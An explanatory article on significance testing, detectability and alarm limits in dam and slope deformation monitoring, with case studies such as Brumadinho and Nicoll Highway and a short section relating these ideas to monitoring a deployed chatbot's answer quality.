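# Statistical significance tests and alarm limits in continuous monitoring, from land surveying to deployed AI systems

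## The two questions behind a monitoring alarm

Deformation monitoring is the repeated measurement of a structure or a piece of ground to find out whether it is changing shape or position. Surveyors monitor dams, bridges, open pit mines and slopes, mostly because movement can give warning of a collapse. But movement does not always mean danger. A concrete dam bends back and forth with the reservoir level and the seasonal temperature, and an earth dam settles under its own weight for years. Surveyors therefore ask whether each movement is larger than measurement error and whether it is larger than the structure can tolerate. They answer the first question with a statistical significance test and the second with an alarm limit that engineers set in advance.

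Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem. When they monitor a chatbot's answers for signs that something has gone wrong, for example, they too must decide whether a change is real or due to chance, and whether it is serious. Surveyors have the easier case, since a dam is a solid object whose position they can measure.

### Two surveys of one dam

A survey crew sets up reference points in stable ground, outside the area that the dam and its reservoir can disturb. It then mounts monitoring points on the dam. The crew works out coordinates for every monitoring point by measuring angles and distances from the reference points, or by satellite positioning. One complete survey is called an epoch. Some months later the crew repeats the work, and the change in a point's position between the two epochs is its displacement.

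The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Structural Deformation Surveying* (2002), a manual for surveyors of locks and dams, calls for at least four reference points for horizontal position and preferably six, partly so that a crew can notice when one has moved. It suggests four surveys a year after a reservoir first fills, and one every year or two for a stable dam. It calls for continuous monitoring only when a structure is in distress or a reservoir is filling for the first time.

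### Why an unmoved point seems to move

A point's measured coordinates will differ between two epochs even if the point has not moved. The crew may have centred the instrument slightly differently over its mark or aimed slightly to one side of the target. Layers of warm and cool air also bend the line of sight. *Increasing Public and Environmental Safety through Integrated Monitoring and Analysis* (Chrzanowski, Szostak-Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2007) reports that if the temperature gradient across the line of sight changes by 0.1 °C per metre, a target 1,000 metres away appears to shift by more than 4 centimetres. Across one open pit mine, the apparent position of a target 1,500 metres away changed by up to 20 centimetres between night and day.

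Bent light causes a systematic error, which pushes a whole run of readings the same way. Surveyors reduce it by calibration, by correction, or by averaging over a full day. They also try to find and throw out blunders, such as misreading a levelling rod by a tenth of a foot. Random error remains, and it is as likely to push a reading up as down. The usual significance test allows only for random error, so any systematic error left in the readings can be mistaken for real movement.

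The standard deviation, the usual measure of random error, is roughly the typical distance between a single measurement and the average of many. If a height measurement has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres and its errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of repeated readings will fall within 2 millimetres of the average and about 95% within 4. A displacement contains the errors of two surveys, so its standard deviation is larger than that of either survey.

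### What a significance test can and cannot show

The surveyor begins by assuming that the point has not moved. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis, and the surveyor keeps it unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The surveyor then works out how large a difference measurement error alone could plausibly produce and uses that as the critical value. If the measured displacement is larger, the surveyor rejects the null hypothesis and calls the change significant.

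Surveyors usually work at the 95% confidence level, which means that measurement error alone will exceed the critical value in 5% of comparisons. A crew that tests 100 unmoved points should expect about five to look as if they had moved. This 5% false alarm rate is not the probability that a particular point with a significant result stood still, which also depends on how common real movements are.

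A result below the critical value may mean that the point did not move, or that it moved too little for the instruments to detect. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size. In a worked example from the US Army Corps of Engineers, the critical value for a vertical movement is about 5.5 millimetres. If a point rises by exactly that much, random error is as likely to shrink the measured rise as to enlarge it, so the test detects the movement about half the time and its power is about 50%. Larger movements are easier to detect, and better instruments raise the power for movements of every size.

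Statistical significance also does not measure danger. With a precise enough instrument, a surveyor can establish that a dam has moved by a fraction of a millimetre, even though a movement that small is no cause for concern.

### The rule in three steps

This is why surveyors add a specified limit: the size of change at which someone must act. Engineers set it from what the structure can tolerate, by methods that have little to do with the precision of the survey. The full surveying rule then has three steps:

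1. Check whether the measured change is statistically significant.
2. Compare its size with the specified limit.
3. Review whether movements below the limit still imply a risk.

The first two steps make a two-stage rule, under which an alarm sounds only if the change is significant and its measured size exceeds the limit. This rule can produce a false alarm, which sounds when no change that matters has occurred, or a missed alarm, when the true change exceeds the limit but no alarm sounds. Missed alarms are obviously harmful, but false alarms also do damage. Chrzanowski and colleagues point out that they are expensive and lead people to misjudge the state of the structure. For a given set of measurements, a stricter test produces fewer false alarms but more missed ones.

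Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Measured size above the limit | Measured size below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Alarm | No alarm, but review the movement |
| Not significant | No alarm, but measure again | No alarm |

The simplest case is a change that is both statistically significant and above the limit. The US Army Corps of Engineers describes an earth embankment that slumped by 3.1 feet (nearly a metre), measured with an instrument accurate to 0.005 foot. Measurement error cannot explain the slump, which would almost certainly exceed any alarm limit.

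The other cases are more troubling, and a dam collapse in Brazil provides examples. Dam I, a tailings dam near Brumadinho that held back mining waste, collapsed on January 25, 2019, killing more than 200 people. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) reviews the measurements from before the collapse.

A ground radar scanned the face of the dam every three minutes, and its maps occasionally showed movements of up to 700 millimetres a month, which would exceed almost any limit. The panel concluded that these readings were mainly noise from vegetation, moisture and humid air, because the radar detected no movement along the concrete drains, where nothing grew. Such a change is above the limit but not significant, provided the surveyor tests it against the error the radar actually had on that site. The manufacturer quoted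 a precision of 3 millimetres a month, and a test based on that figure would have classed the noise as real movement.

The 14 survey markers along the crest of the same dam illustrate the case where a change is neither significant nor above the limit. Surveyors measured them about once a month and found no clear trend above the variation in the measurements, so the two-stage rule rightly gives no alarm. But Robertson and colleagues add that the system could not detect small deformations, so the lack of a clear trend was weak evidence that the dam was still. In statistical terms, the survey had little power to detect slow movement.

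A change can also be significant but below the limit. In the worked example from the US Army Corps of Engineers, a point has moved 6.3 millimetres horizontally, which is more than the survey error of 4.2 millimetres, so the movement is probably real. But if the structure normally moves back and forth by 10 millimetres over a year, the result fits its expected behaviour, and a limit set above 10 millimetres would not trigger an alarm. Most movements of this kind are harmless, which makes the dangerous ones hard to spot.

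### The step that people forget

Dam I was also really moving, though slowly. Satellite images that the panel analysed after the collapse show mostly downward movement of less than 36 millimetres a year, somewhat faster in the wet season. Robertson and colleagues judged this consistent with the long-term settlement of such a dam and not, by itself, a sign of coming failure. This movement would not have exceeded an alarm limit set high enough to allow for ordinary settlement, even if the measurements had been perfect.

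The movement was dangerous because the tailings were loose, mostly saturated and brittle, so a very small strain could make them lose their strength. The panel attributed the collapse to slow internal creep combined with the weakening effect of heavy rain. Some warning signs were not in the displacement record: the slope was steep, the water level inside the dam was high, and water had seeped from its face for decades. A reviewer who considered the slow settlement alongside these facts would have had reason to ask whether the dam could withstand even a few centimetres of movement. This is easier to say with hindsight, and nobody had the panel's satellite analysis at the time. Specialists who later reprocessed satellite images by another method went further than the panel, arguing that parts of the dam sped up in the last months in a way that settlement cannot explain.

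The third step is easy to forget because it is the only one of the three that is hard to automate. A computer can compare a displacement with a critical value and a limit. The monitoring software that Chrzanowski and colleagues describe can email a list of people or set off a siren when displacement, velocity or acceleration reaches a preset value. Below that value it sends no message, and people can easily come to treat this as a finding that all is well. The third step needs someone to look at the record when no alarm has sounded. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Instrumentation of Embankment Dams and Levees* (2020) states that instrumentation "cannot substitute for persons who are skilled, diligent, and responsible."

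### What it means to monitor an AI system

Now suppose a company uses a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The chatbot produces perhaps many thousands of answers a day, too many for anyone to read, so the company passes a sample to a grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person. The grader labels each answer as acceptable or as a failure. The company uses the labels to compute a number, such as the share of answers that are wrong or harmful, or the share in which the chatbot refuses to help. It compares that number with a baseline, such as the first month after launch, and raises an alarm when the difference meets some rule. Continuous monitoring of a deployed AI system consists of a stream of outputs, a number computed from them, a baseline and an alarm.

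The surveyors' questions also apply to monitoring a chatbot. Suppose the grader checks 10,000 answers a day and flags 100 of them on an ordinary day. The count will vary even if nothing about the chatbot or its users changes, because different people ask different questions each day. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 10. A count of 130 would then be very unlikely to occur by chance, so the change is significant. But if the company has decided to act at 200, the change is below the limit, and the two-stage rule gives no alarm.

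A reviewer might still open the flagged answers and find that most of the extra 30 give wrong doses for the same medicine. This review is the third step. It matters here, as it did at Dam I, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger when the harm is concentrated in one place.

Copying the rule directly is difficult for two reasons. The first is that baselines drift. A surveyor can anchor reference points in rock and check from time to time that they haven't moved, but a chatbot has no equivalent fixed reference. Its users ask about different things in December than in June, the company replaces the underlying model or rewrites its instructions, and the grader may change when its maker updates it. Any of these can move the number without the chatbot having become worse, and they can also mask a slow decline.

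The second difficulty is that the company doesn't know the true failure rate. A surveyor can calibrate a distance-measuring instrument against a known length, but the company has only the grader's labels, and graders flag some good answers and miss some failures. Of the 100 answers flagged on an ordinary day, 50 might be good, while the grader misses another 200 real failures. The chatbot would then be failing 250 times in 10,000, or 2.5%, although the grader flags 1%. If the company meant its limit of 200 to apply to real failures, the chatbot would already exceed it on an ordinary day without setting off the alarm.

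## Testing whether a measured movement is real

A significance test is only as reliable as the surveyor's estimate of measurement error, so most of the work comes before the test. The surveyor first removes blunders and combines the readings of each epoch into coordinates of known precision, then compares the epochs. *Determination of Point Displacements in the Geodetic Network* (2006) places the test after the coordinate calculation and before a full analysis of how the structure is deforming.

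Suppose a crew monitors the height of a point on the crest of a dam by levelling, which means reading a graduated staff through a horizontal telescope. In each epoch, the crew measures the point's height relative to a reference point four times. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres.

### Screening for blunders

In the first epoch the four runs give heights of 12.341, 12.343, 12.340 and 12.352 metres. The average is 12.344, and the last run lies 8 millimetres above it. Surveyors call this difference between a reading and the adjusted value a residual.

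The Dutch geodesist Willem Baarda published data snooping, a method for judging residuals, in 1968. It is now standard practice in surveying, according to *A half century of Baarda's concept of reliability*, a review of his work. The surveyor divides each reading's residual by the residual's standard deviation. Here that standard deviation is 1.73 millimetres, slightly less than the 2 millimetres for a single reading, because each reading shifts the average towards itself. The fourth run scores 4.6. Random error alone produces a score beyond 1.96 in 5% of cases and beyond 3.29 in 0.1%. The stricter limit suits a large network, where a surveyor screens hundreds of readings and would reject many good ones at 1.96.

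The third run scores −2.3, which is also beyond 1.96, although nothing is wrong with it. The blunder in the fourth run has dragged the average away from it. This is why the surveyor deals with only the worst reading and then calculates everything again. Teunissen (2024), in *Network quality control*, divides the work into detection, identification and adaptation:

1. **Detection.** The surveyor divides each residual by the standard deviation of a run, squares the results and adds them up. The total is 22.5. With four readings and one unknown height there are three spare readings, or degrees of freedom, and random error alone would push the total above 7.81 only 5% of the time. Something is wrong.
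2. **Identification.** The fourth run has the largest score, so it is the likeliest culprit.
3. **Adaptation.** The crew repeats that run and gets 12.342. The average is now 12.3415 metres and the total falls to 1.25, well within the expected range.

Without this step the height would have been 2.5 millimetres too high, enough to pass for a small movement of the dam.

Data snooping looks for one blunder at a time. Kok's *On data snooping and multiple outlier testing* extends it to several, but describes the extended procedure as heuristic, meaning that it usually works but is not guaranteed to. Several blunders together can make a sound reading look like the outlier. If the third run had also come out at 12.352, the average would have been 12.347, and the reading furthest from it would have been the first one, which was sound.

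The test can also miss small blunders. Teunissen gives a formula for the minimal detectable bias, the size of blunder that the test detects with a stated probability. For four runs of this precision, it is 6.5 millimetres at a 5% significance level and 80% power. An undetected blunder of that size shifts the average by a quarter as much, or 1.6 millimetres.

### Adjusting each epoch

When all the runs are equally precise, the best estimate of the height is their average. A real network has many points, each connected to several others by readings of different kinds and quality, and the readings never agree perfectly. Surveyors reconcile them by least squares, which chooses the coordinates that minimise the weighted sum of squared residuals. Each weight is inversely proportional to the reading's variance, so a run with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre counts four times as much as one with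 a standard deviation of 2 millimetres.

In matrix form, the estimated coordinates are

x̂ = (AᵀQ⁻¹A)⁻¹AᵀQ⁻¹y

where y is the list of readings, A records which coordinates each reading depends on, and Q holds the variances of the readings (their squared standard deviations) and any links between their errors. The precision of the result is (AᵀQ⁻¹A)⁻¹. For the point on the crest this gives a variance of 1, so the adjusted height has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre.

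The second formula does not contain the readings, so, as Teunissen points out, a surveyor can calculate a network's precision before anyone goes into the field, and plan more readings or choose a better instrument if the precision is too poor. But the formula takes Q as given. If the surveyor enters 1 millimetre for an instrument that achieves only 3, the network will be three times less precise than calculated.

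### Comparing two epochs

Some months later the crew repeats the survey and gets an adjusted height of 12.3382 metres. The point seems to have sunk by 3.3 millimetres. Each height has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the variances of independent errors add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 millimetres. The measured movement is significant at the 5% level because it exceeds the critical value of 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.8 millimetres.

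A surveyor can also square the ratio of the displacement to its standard deviation, which gives 5.4, and compare it with 1.96² = 3.84. The answer is the same, but the squared form extends to any number of points. The surveyor lists all the displacements in a vector d. A covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each displacement and, for every pair, a covariance that measures how far their errors rise and fall together. The test statistic is

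T = dᵀΣ⁻¹d

If nothing has moved, T follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of one. Its 5% critical value is 3.84 for one coordinate, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three.

The covariances can change the result of the test. Suppose two points on the crest each seem to have sunk by 2.5 millimetres. If their errors are independent, T is 6.25, which is significant. But if the crew reached both points through the same stretch of levelling, an error in that stretch could make both appear to sink. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, T falls to 4.2, which is not significant. If one point had appeared to rise and the other to sink by 2.5 millimetres, the same correlation would have raised T to 12.5, because a shared error cannot make two points appear to move in opposite directions.

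So far the surveyor has relied on a known standard deviation of 2 millimetres for each run. If that figure is uncertain, the surveyor can estimate it from the residuals of the two epochs. Σ is then split into a matrix Q_d, which describes the relative precision of the displacements, and a variance factor s², which sets the overall scale and comes from the residuals. With h coordinates in the test, the statistic becomes

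F = dᵀQ_d⁻¹d / (h × s²)

and its critical value comes from the F distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s². The two epochs in the example have only six degrees of freedom between them. Even if the residuals confirm the figure of 2 millimetres exactly, the critical value rises from 3.84 to 5.99, or from 2.8 to 3.5 millimetres of movement. The 3.3 millimetres are then no longer significant. With a hundred degrees of freedom the two tests almost agree, which is one reason to take more readings than the calculation strictly needs.

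### Finding the point that moved

A dam has many monitoring points, and testing each one separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With three unmoved points and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. In 1971 the German geodesist Hans Pelzer proposed the global congruence test, which tests a group of points together. The null hypothesis is that the whole group has kept its shape between the epochs. The surveyor calculates one value of T for the group and compares it with a single critical value, so the chance of a false alarm for the group stays at 5%.

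If the test rejects the hypothesis, at least one point has probably moved. The surveyor finds the point that contributes most to T, reclassifies it as displaced, and repeats the test on the remaining points until they pass.

Suppose the crew levels three crest points separately, each to 1 millimetre, and finds that they have sunk by 3.3, 0.8 and 5.0 millimetres. T is 18.3, far above 7.81, and the third point contributes most of it. Without that point, T is 5.77, below the critical value of 5.99 for two coordinates, so the procedure stops and classifies the first point as stable. The same 3.3 millimetres were significant when the surveyor tested that point alone, but including the second point raises the critical value while adding little to T. A surveyor who tests the three points separately but tightens each test to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% also classifies the first point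 as stable, because the critical value rises to 3.4 millimetres. Baarda reduces such conflicts by choosing the significance levels so that the group test and the single tests detect an error of a given size with the same probability, a method Teunissen uses for blunders.

Locating the moved point is harder when no point is known to be stable. Levelling between three crest points gives only their relative heights. Suppose the surveyor compares epochs by holding the average height of the three fixed. If one point sinks by 6 millimetres, it appears to sink by 4 and the other two appear to rise by 2, an effect surveyors call smearing. If two points both sink by 6 millimetres, they appear to sink by 2 and the stable point appears to rise by 4, so the surveyor would wrongly identify the stable point as the one that moved. With only three points, the surveyor cannot tell from the readings which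 of these happened. In a larger network, the surveyor usually can if most of the points are stable.

*A New Sequential Statistical Test Procedure from Observation Differences* (2023) criticises searching for displaced points one by one, because each step assumes that only one point has moved, and a point wrongly reclassified at one step is not examined again at the next. It proposes comparing all combinations of possibly displaced points, using simulated data to set critical values that keep the false alarm rate at the chosen level despite the many comparisons. In such searches, a model with more displaced points always fits the readings better, so the surveyor needs a rule for when to stop adding points.

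### The smallest movement that a survey can find

As the previous section explained, a survey misses a true movement equal to the critical value, here 2.8 millimetres, about half the time.

To find a movement in 80% of surveys, the surveyor needs a true displacement so large that only 20% of the measured values fall below the critical value. In a bell curve, 20% of values lie more than 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true displacement must therefore lie 0.84 standard deviations above the critical value, which itself lies 1.96 above zero:

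minimal detectable displacement = (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.41 = 4.0 millimetres

*Influence of network configuration and stochastic model* gives the same result in chi-square form. For one coordinate, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the squared ratio of true displacement to standard deviation must reach 7.85, so the displacement must be at least 2.80 standard deviations. For three coordinates tested together, the squared ratio must reach 10.9. If each coordinate had the precision of the levelling example, the minimal detectable displacement would rise to 4.7 millimetres.

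This number is more useful for planning than the critical value, because it tells the surveyor how large a movement the survey would probably have detected. If a dam's engineers need to know about a movement of 3 millimetres, the crew's survey is inadequate, however carefully the crew works. To detect smaller movements, the surveyor can buy a better instrument or add readings. In one experiment in *Influence of network configuration and stochastic model*, six points were linked by 11 height differences, each with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. Movements were easier to detect at the points with five links than at those with three. Four more readings linked every point to every other, and the minimal detectable displacement was then 1.5 millimetres at all six. Extra readings helped even when they were only half as precise as the originals.

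### Significant but below the detectable size

The crew's 3.3 millimetres are statistically significant because they exceed the critical value of 2.8, but they fall below the 4.0 millimetres that the survey can reliably detect. Both can be true because the critical value is calculated for a point that has not moved, and the detectability threshold for one that has. Prószyński and Łapiński studied the range between the two thresholds, and *Influence of network configuration and stochastic model* applies their analysis to levelling networks.

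The zone is widest for a single height, where the two squared thresholds are 3.84 and 7.85. It narrows as more coordinates enter the test, and the thresholds cross between seven and eight coordinates. In larger tests the detectability threshold is the lower of the two, because random error also adds to T, by one unit per coordinate on average, and so helps a real movement exceed the critical value.

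The point on the crest has probably moved, but the survey gives only a rough idea of how far. If the true movement were exactly 3.3 millimetres, about a third of such surveys would miss it. Only a measured value above 2.8 millimetres counts as significant, so the test would detect a true movement of 2 millimetres about 29% of the time, and would nearly always overstate it when it did. A surveyor who compares significant displacements with an alarm limit should expect the small ones to be exaggerated.

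One remedy is to raise the critical value towards the detectability threshold. Testing at 1.5% instead of 5% would raise the value to 3.4 millimetres and remove the crew's result from the zone, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting a true movement of 4.0 millimetres from 80% to 64%. For most dams it seems better to keep the 5% test and measure the point again.

### The rule of three or five

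Many surveyors skip the distribution tables and call a displacement significant when it is more than three times its standard deviation, or more than five times. Savšek (2017), in *An alternative approach to testing displacements in a geodetic network*, argues that such constants hide the risk that the surveyor is accepting. In the levelling example the choice has these consequences:

| Displacement divided by its standard deviation must exceed | Critical value | False alarm rate | Movement found with 80% power |
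|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 2.8 mm | 5% | 4.0 mm |
| 3 | 4.2 mm | 0.27% | 5.4 mm |
| 5 | 7.1 mm | less than one in a million | 8.3 mm |

Savšek considers a 5% risk sufficient for most dams and bridges, and 1% appropriate for critical structures such as nuclear power plants. By that standard, engineers who use either rule of thumb report movements too late.

The right constant also depends on how many directions the point can move in. In a horizontal network, the displacement is a length, so it is never negative and does not follow a bell curve. Savšek therefore found the critical values by simulation for several Slovenian networks that monitor dams and geological faults. The simulation generated many sets of random errors for points that had not moved and recorded how often the ratio exceeded each value. At a 5% risk, the average critical value was 2.36 in two dimensions and 2.02 in three.

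The value falls again in three dimensions, although it would be about 2.80 if all three coordinates were equally precise. This is probably because heights in these networks were much less precise than horizontal positions, so nearly all the error lay in one direction and the test behaved almost as it does for a single height. This supports Savšek's advice to simulate each network instead of using a fixed constant.

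Still, the factor of three has some advantages. In one of Savšek's networks, which has 41 points, testing each point at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms per epoch even if nothing had moved, while a factor of three would produce one every few epochs. The larger factor also allows for an underestimated standard deviation, which is common in continuous monitoring.

### When the stated precision is too good

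An instrument that runs continuously for years may not perform as it did in the manufacturer's tests. In *Testing the accuracy of measured values in continuous long-term geodetic monitoring*, Vaněček and Štroner (2016) analysed four and a half years of hourly measurements at a brown coal mine in North Bohemia. They used an automatic total station, which measures angles and distances, to monitor the surrounding slopes from a glazed shelter in the middle of the mine. They estimated its precision from the differences between consecutive readings to reference points.

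The instrument's horizontal directions had a standard deviation of 0.66 milligon, compared with the manufacturer's declared 0.15. (A full circle has 400,000 milligons.) For a target 1,000 metres away, that is a sideways error of about 10 millimetres instead of 2.4. A surveyor who relied on the declared figure and tested at the 5% level would get a false alarm in about two thirds of comparisons. But the distances were about twice as precise as declared, so a test based on the manufacturer's figure would have missed movements that the instrument could detect.

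Directions and distances were also less precise in summer than in winter, so a surveyor who uses one standard deviation for the whole year will get more false alarms in the warm months. When Vaněček and Štroner tested whether the instrument was wearing out, they found statistically significant trends in its precision but dismissed them as too small to matter. Surveyors likewise distinguish between movements that are statistically significant and movements that are large enough to matter.

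Even 0.66 milligon may be too low for comparing readings taken months apart. An error that lasts for several hours, such as the bending of light by warm air, affects two consecutive readings almost equally and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It does not cancel when a surveyor compares a July reading with a January one. The F test does not solve this either. If warm air lowers all four of the crew's levelling runs by 2 millimetres, the runs still agree and the residuals show nothing unusual.

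Errors that persist from one reading to the next matter most when surveyors average many readings. Suppose a sensor measures the crest point once a day with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. If the daily errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetre. But if errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, the 100 readings provide about as much information as six independent ones. The standard deviation of the average is then about 0.4 millimetre. To compare two such averages, the surveyor needs a critical value of about 1.15 millimetres, whereas the formula for independent errors gives 0.28 millimetre.

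*Noise in GPS coordinate time series* examines three years of daily GPS positions from 23 stations around the world. The errors best fit a mixture of white noise, which is independent from day to day, and flicker noise, which wanders slowly and can look like real movement for months. A surveyor who assumes pure white noise may understate the error in a station's velocity by a factor of 5 to 11. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would then give a false alarm about 70% of the time at a factor of 5, and about 86% at a factor of 11.

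These factors apply to velocities estimated from long series, including those from a system that reports a slope's velocity every day. They would be smaller for a comparison of two short surveys made a year apart. The surveyor can correct for correlated errors by including flicker noise in Σ, or by estimating the error from a long record of points known to be stable, preferably over several years so that the record covers every season. Either correction brings the false alarm rate back towards 5%, but it also shows that the system can detect only larger movements than the uncorrected calculation suggested. If the standard deviation in the levelling example were five times as large, the minimal detectable displacement would be 20 millimetres instead of 4.

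## Where alarm limits come from in engineering

A more precise instrument lets a crew detect smaller movements in a dam, but it does not change how much movement the dam can tolerate. Engineers therefore base alarm limits mainly on how a structure fails.

### Working back from a failure

In its manual on embankment instruments, the US Army Corps of Engineers advises designers to choose alarm limits before anyone takes a reading. The designer identifies a way the dam could fail, works out the condition at which that failure would begin, and sets the limit below it.

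One example in the manual is a new earth dam between slopes of broken rock. The soil may settle unevenly where it meets the rock and open a crack. Water flowing through the crack can then carry soil away until the dam breaches. As a rule of thumb, cracking becomes a concern once the dam has settled by 3–5% of its height during construction, or by 1–2% afterwards. The Corps therefore sets the limit below 3% during construction and below 1% afterwards, so that people downstream have time to leave. For a dam 50 metres high, the limit is below 1.5 metres during construction and below 0.5 metres afterwards. A crew that can detect a movement of 4 millimetres has far more precision than these limits require.

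How far the limit should lie below the danger point depends on how fast the danger grows and how long people need to respond. Suppose a flood is raising the water pressure under a levee, and the ground behind the levee will burst when the water in a measuring pipe reaches 10 metres. The water rises 0.2 metres an hour, and a crew needs eight hours to pile up sandbags. It will rise 1.6 metres in that time, so the limit can be no higher than 8.4 metres. If someone reads the pipe only every five hours, the water could rise another metre before anyone notices, so the limit must be no higher than 7.4 metres. An instrument error of 5 centimetres would lower it by only another 5 centimetres.

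Whether a reading is alarming depends on where it is taken. Below a dam on cavernous limestone, the water in a pipe may rise by 5 feet (1.5 metres) simply because the river has risen. In compacted clay the same rise would be alarming, and the US Army Corps of Engineers suggests that even 1 foot could cross a limit there. A sudden fall can also be a sign of danger, because water may have found a new way out. Crews measure sideways movement inside a dam by lowering a probe, called an inclinometer, down a tube. If the probe gets stuck, the Corps provisionally treats the missing reading as a crossed limit, because moving soil may have sheared the tube.

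### Limits that come from experience

Engineers cannot always calculate the point at which a failure begins. The US Army Corps of Engineers therefore also lists starting values, which it bases on experience with its own dams and levees. A change of this size prompts an engineer to evaluate the reading:

| Instrument | What it measures | Change that prompts an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Crack pins | Width of a crack | 2.5 mm between readings |
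| Inclinometer | Sideways movement below the surface | 6.4 mm between readings |
| Survey points | Movement of marks on the surface | 12.7 mm between readings |
| Extensometer with anchored points | Stretching or compression of the ground | 6.4 mm |
| Extensometer with a magnetic reader | Stretching or compression of the ground | 38 mm |
| Seepage gauge | Flow of water through or under the dam | More than 10% at a constant load |
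| Settlement gauge | Sinking | Any reading that does not show the sinking slow down, if the load is unchanged |

The ground can tolerate the same movement whichever of the two extensometers the crew uses, but the magnetic reader is less accurate and has a limit six times as large. If the limit were smaller than the instrument's error, the alarm would sound at random. The instrument's precision therefore determines the smallest limit the crew can use, but the largest safe limit still depends on how much movement the ground can tolerate before it fails.

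For several of these instruments, three consecutive readings that reach the value count as a trend. This rule helps separate lasting movement from a single bad reading, since independent errors seldom push three readings in a row past a limit. It protects less against persistent errors, such as those caused by a summer of warm air. It is also slow, because with monthly readings the third arrives two months after the first. To avoid this delay, the Corps also has engineers evaluate single large readings.

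A limit on the change between readings can miss slow movement. If a survey point sinks by 12 millimetres a year and the crew measures it once a year, it never reaches a limit of 12.7 millimetres between readings, yet after ten years it has sunk by 12 centimetres. The US Army Corps of Engineers warns that several small movements in inclinometer readings can add up to a total that should count as crossing the limit. Engineers therefore need a limit on the total movement as well as on the change between readings.

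One criterion in the manual lets an engineer flag any reading that differs from its usual historical value by more than one standard deviation. The criterion has little to do with failure, and if the readings follow a bell curve, it will flag about 32% of them when nothing is wrong. Francis E. Walter Dam in Pennsylvania, one of the manual's case studies, has 36 piezometers, which measure water pressure in the ground. With daily readings, the criterion would flag about 11 of them on an ordinary day. It would make a poor alarm, though it might help a technician decide which graphs to look at first.

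Limits based on experience also need revision as experience grows. The US Army Corps of Engineers calls for engineers to re-evaluate them periodically, when new measurements come in or someone updates the risk assessment, and to record why they chose each value. Without this record, the next engineer cannot tell whether a limit of 10 millimetres marks the start of a failure or the largest movement anyone had seen.

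### From a second reading to a halt in construction

For some instruments, the US Army Corps of Engineers recommends more than one limit, with a stronger response at each successive limit. Crossing a lower limit, based on typical measurement error, may lead someone to check the reading, and crossing a higher one may halt construction near the instrument. The lower limit serves much the same purpose as the critical value in a significance test, and the higher one is a specified limit.

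Railway engineers can grade their response in a similar way. In one set of limits for a railway line, the control value is the largest movement engineers permit. A warning comes at 60% of that value and an alarm at 80%.

| Movement | Warning | Alarm | Control value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground under the track, up or down | 6.0 mm | 8.0 mm | 10.0 mm |
| Posts for the overhead wires, up or down | 3.0 mm | 4.0 mm | 5.0 mm |
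| Track, sideways | 4.2 mm | 5.6 mm | 7.0 mm |
| Track, upwards | 1.8 mm | 2.4 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Track, downwards | 4.8 mm | 6.4 mm | 8.0 mm |

The limits allow the track to sink by 8 millimetres but rise by only 3. A surveyor measures both directions equally well, so the difference must reflect what the engineers think the track can tolerate. But the limits do affect how precise the survey must be. The levelling crew with a critical value of 2.8 millimetres could not reliably tell a 1.8-millimetre rise from measurement error, so this railway would need better measurements.

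The percentages are a convention, and the time they leave for a response depends on the speed of the movement. A track that sinks 1 millimetre a month takes more than three months to go from the warning value to the control value. At 1 millimetre an hour, it takes about three hours.

### People between the instrument and the siren

The US Army Corps of Engineers advises against connecting automated instruments directly to public sirens. Staff should verify an alarm before they activate an emergency plan.

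Its account of Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky shows how this can work. The dam stands on cavernous limestone, and its failure could flood Nashville. During construction of an underground wall to stop water seeping beneath the dam, completed in 2013, the Corps and the contractor used five alert levels. Level 1 called only for an evaluation of piezometers upstream of an older wall. Work stopped automatically at Levels 4 and 5. The level rose as signs of trouble appeared farther downstream and as they progressed from water pressure to measured movement to visible damage. A whirlpool in the lake or a sudden flow of muddy water below the dam triggered the highest level without any measurement.

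When an automated piezometer crossed a limit, the system emailed and texted the staff. They read the instrument again, looked for damage, checked its calibration and found out whether someone new had taken the reading. They also compared it with nearby instruments, inspected the dam and asked what the builders had been doing at the time. Rainwater running into a pipe was one of the most common causes of these alarms.

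The staff had to treat the reading as correct until they had finished these checks. A significance test starts from the opposite assumption, but wrongly dismissing one reading at Wolf Creek could have led to the dam's failure.

Human verification takes time, so it suits failures that develop over hours or days. If a boulder falls on a railway line a minute before a train arrives, only an automatic signal can help.

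### The limits at Nicoll Highway

Graded limits protect people only if someone acts on them. On April 20, 2004, an excavation about 30 metres deep for an underground railway in Singapore collapsed, taking part of the Nicoll Highway with it and killing four people. Concrete walls held back soft clay on both sides of the pit, and nine levels of steel beams, called struts, held the walls apart. According to the Singapore government's *Committee of Inquiry concludes string of critical design errors caused collapse* (2005), the designers had overestimated the clay's strength, and design and construction errors had also left the strut system about half as strong as it should have been.

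Inclinometers in the walls recorded how far the walls were bending into the pit. Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, reports that the movement exceeded the alarm level and that the level was relaxed twice. Each time, engineers carried out a back analysis, in which a computer model is adjusted until it reproduces the instrument readings. They reduced the model's soil strength until it matched the largest wall movement. But the model did not match the shape of the bent wall, and it predicted rising strut forces when the measured forces were falling. Endicott argues that a correct analysis would have shown a problem with the struts.

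The inquiry warned that a back analysis is dangerous when it becomes "a curve fitting exercise for the purpose of justifying the continuation of work". All the experts agreed that work in that area should have stopped on the basis of the second back analysis. Nobody ordered work to stop, despite repeated breaches of the review levels.

Relaxing a limit can be justified if an engineer based it on a cautious guess about the soil and later measurements show that the soil is stronger. At Nicoll Highway, however, the engineers had to assume weaker soil to explain the movement, which was a reason to stop digging and review the design.

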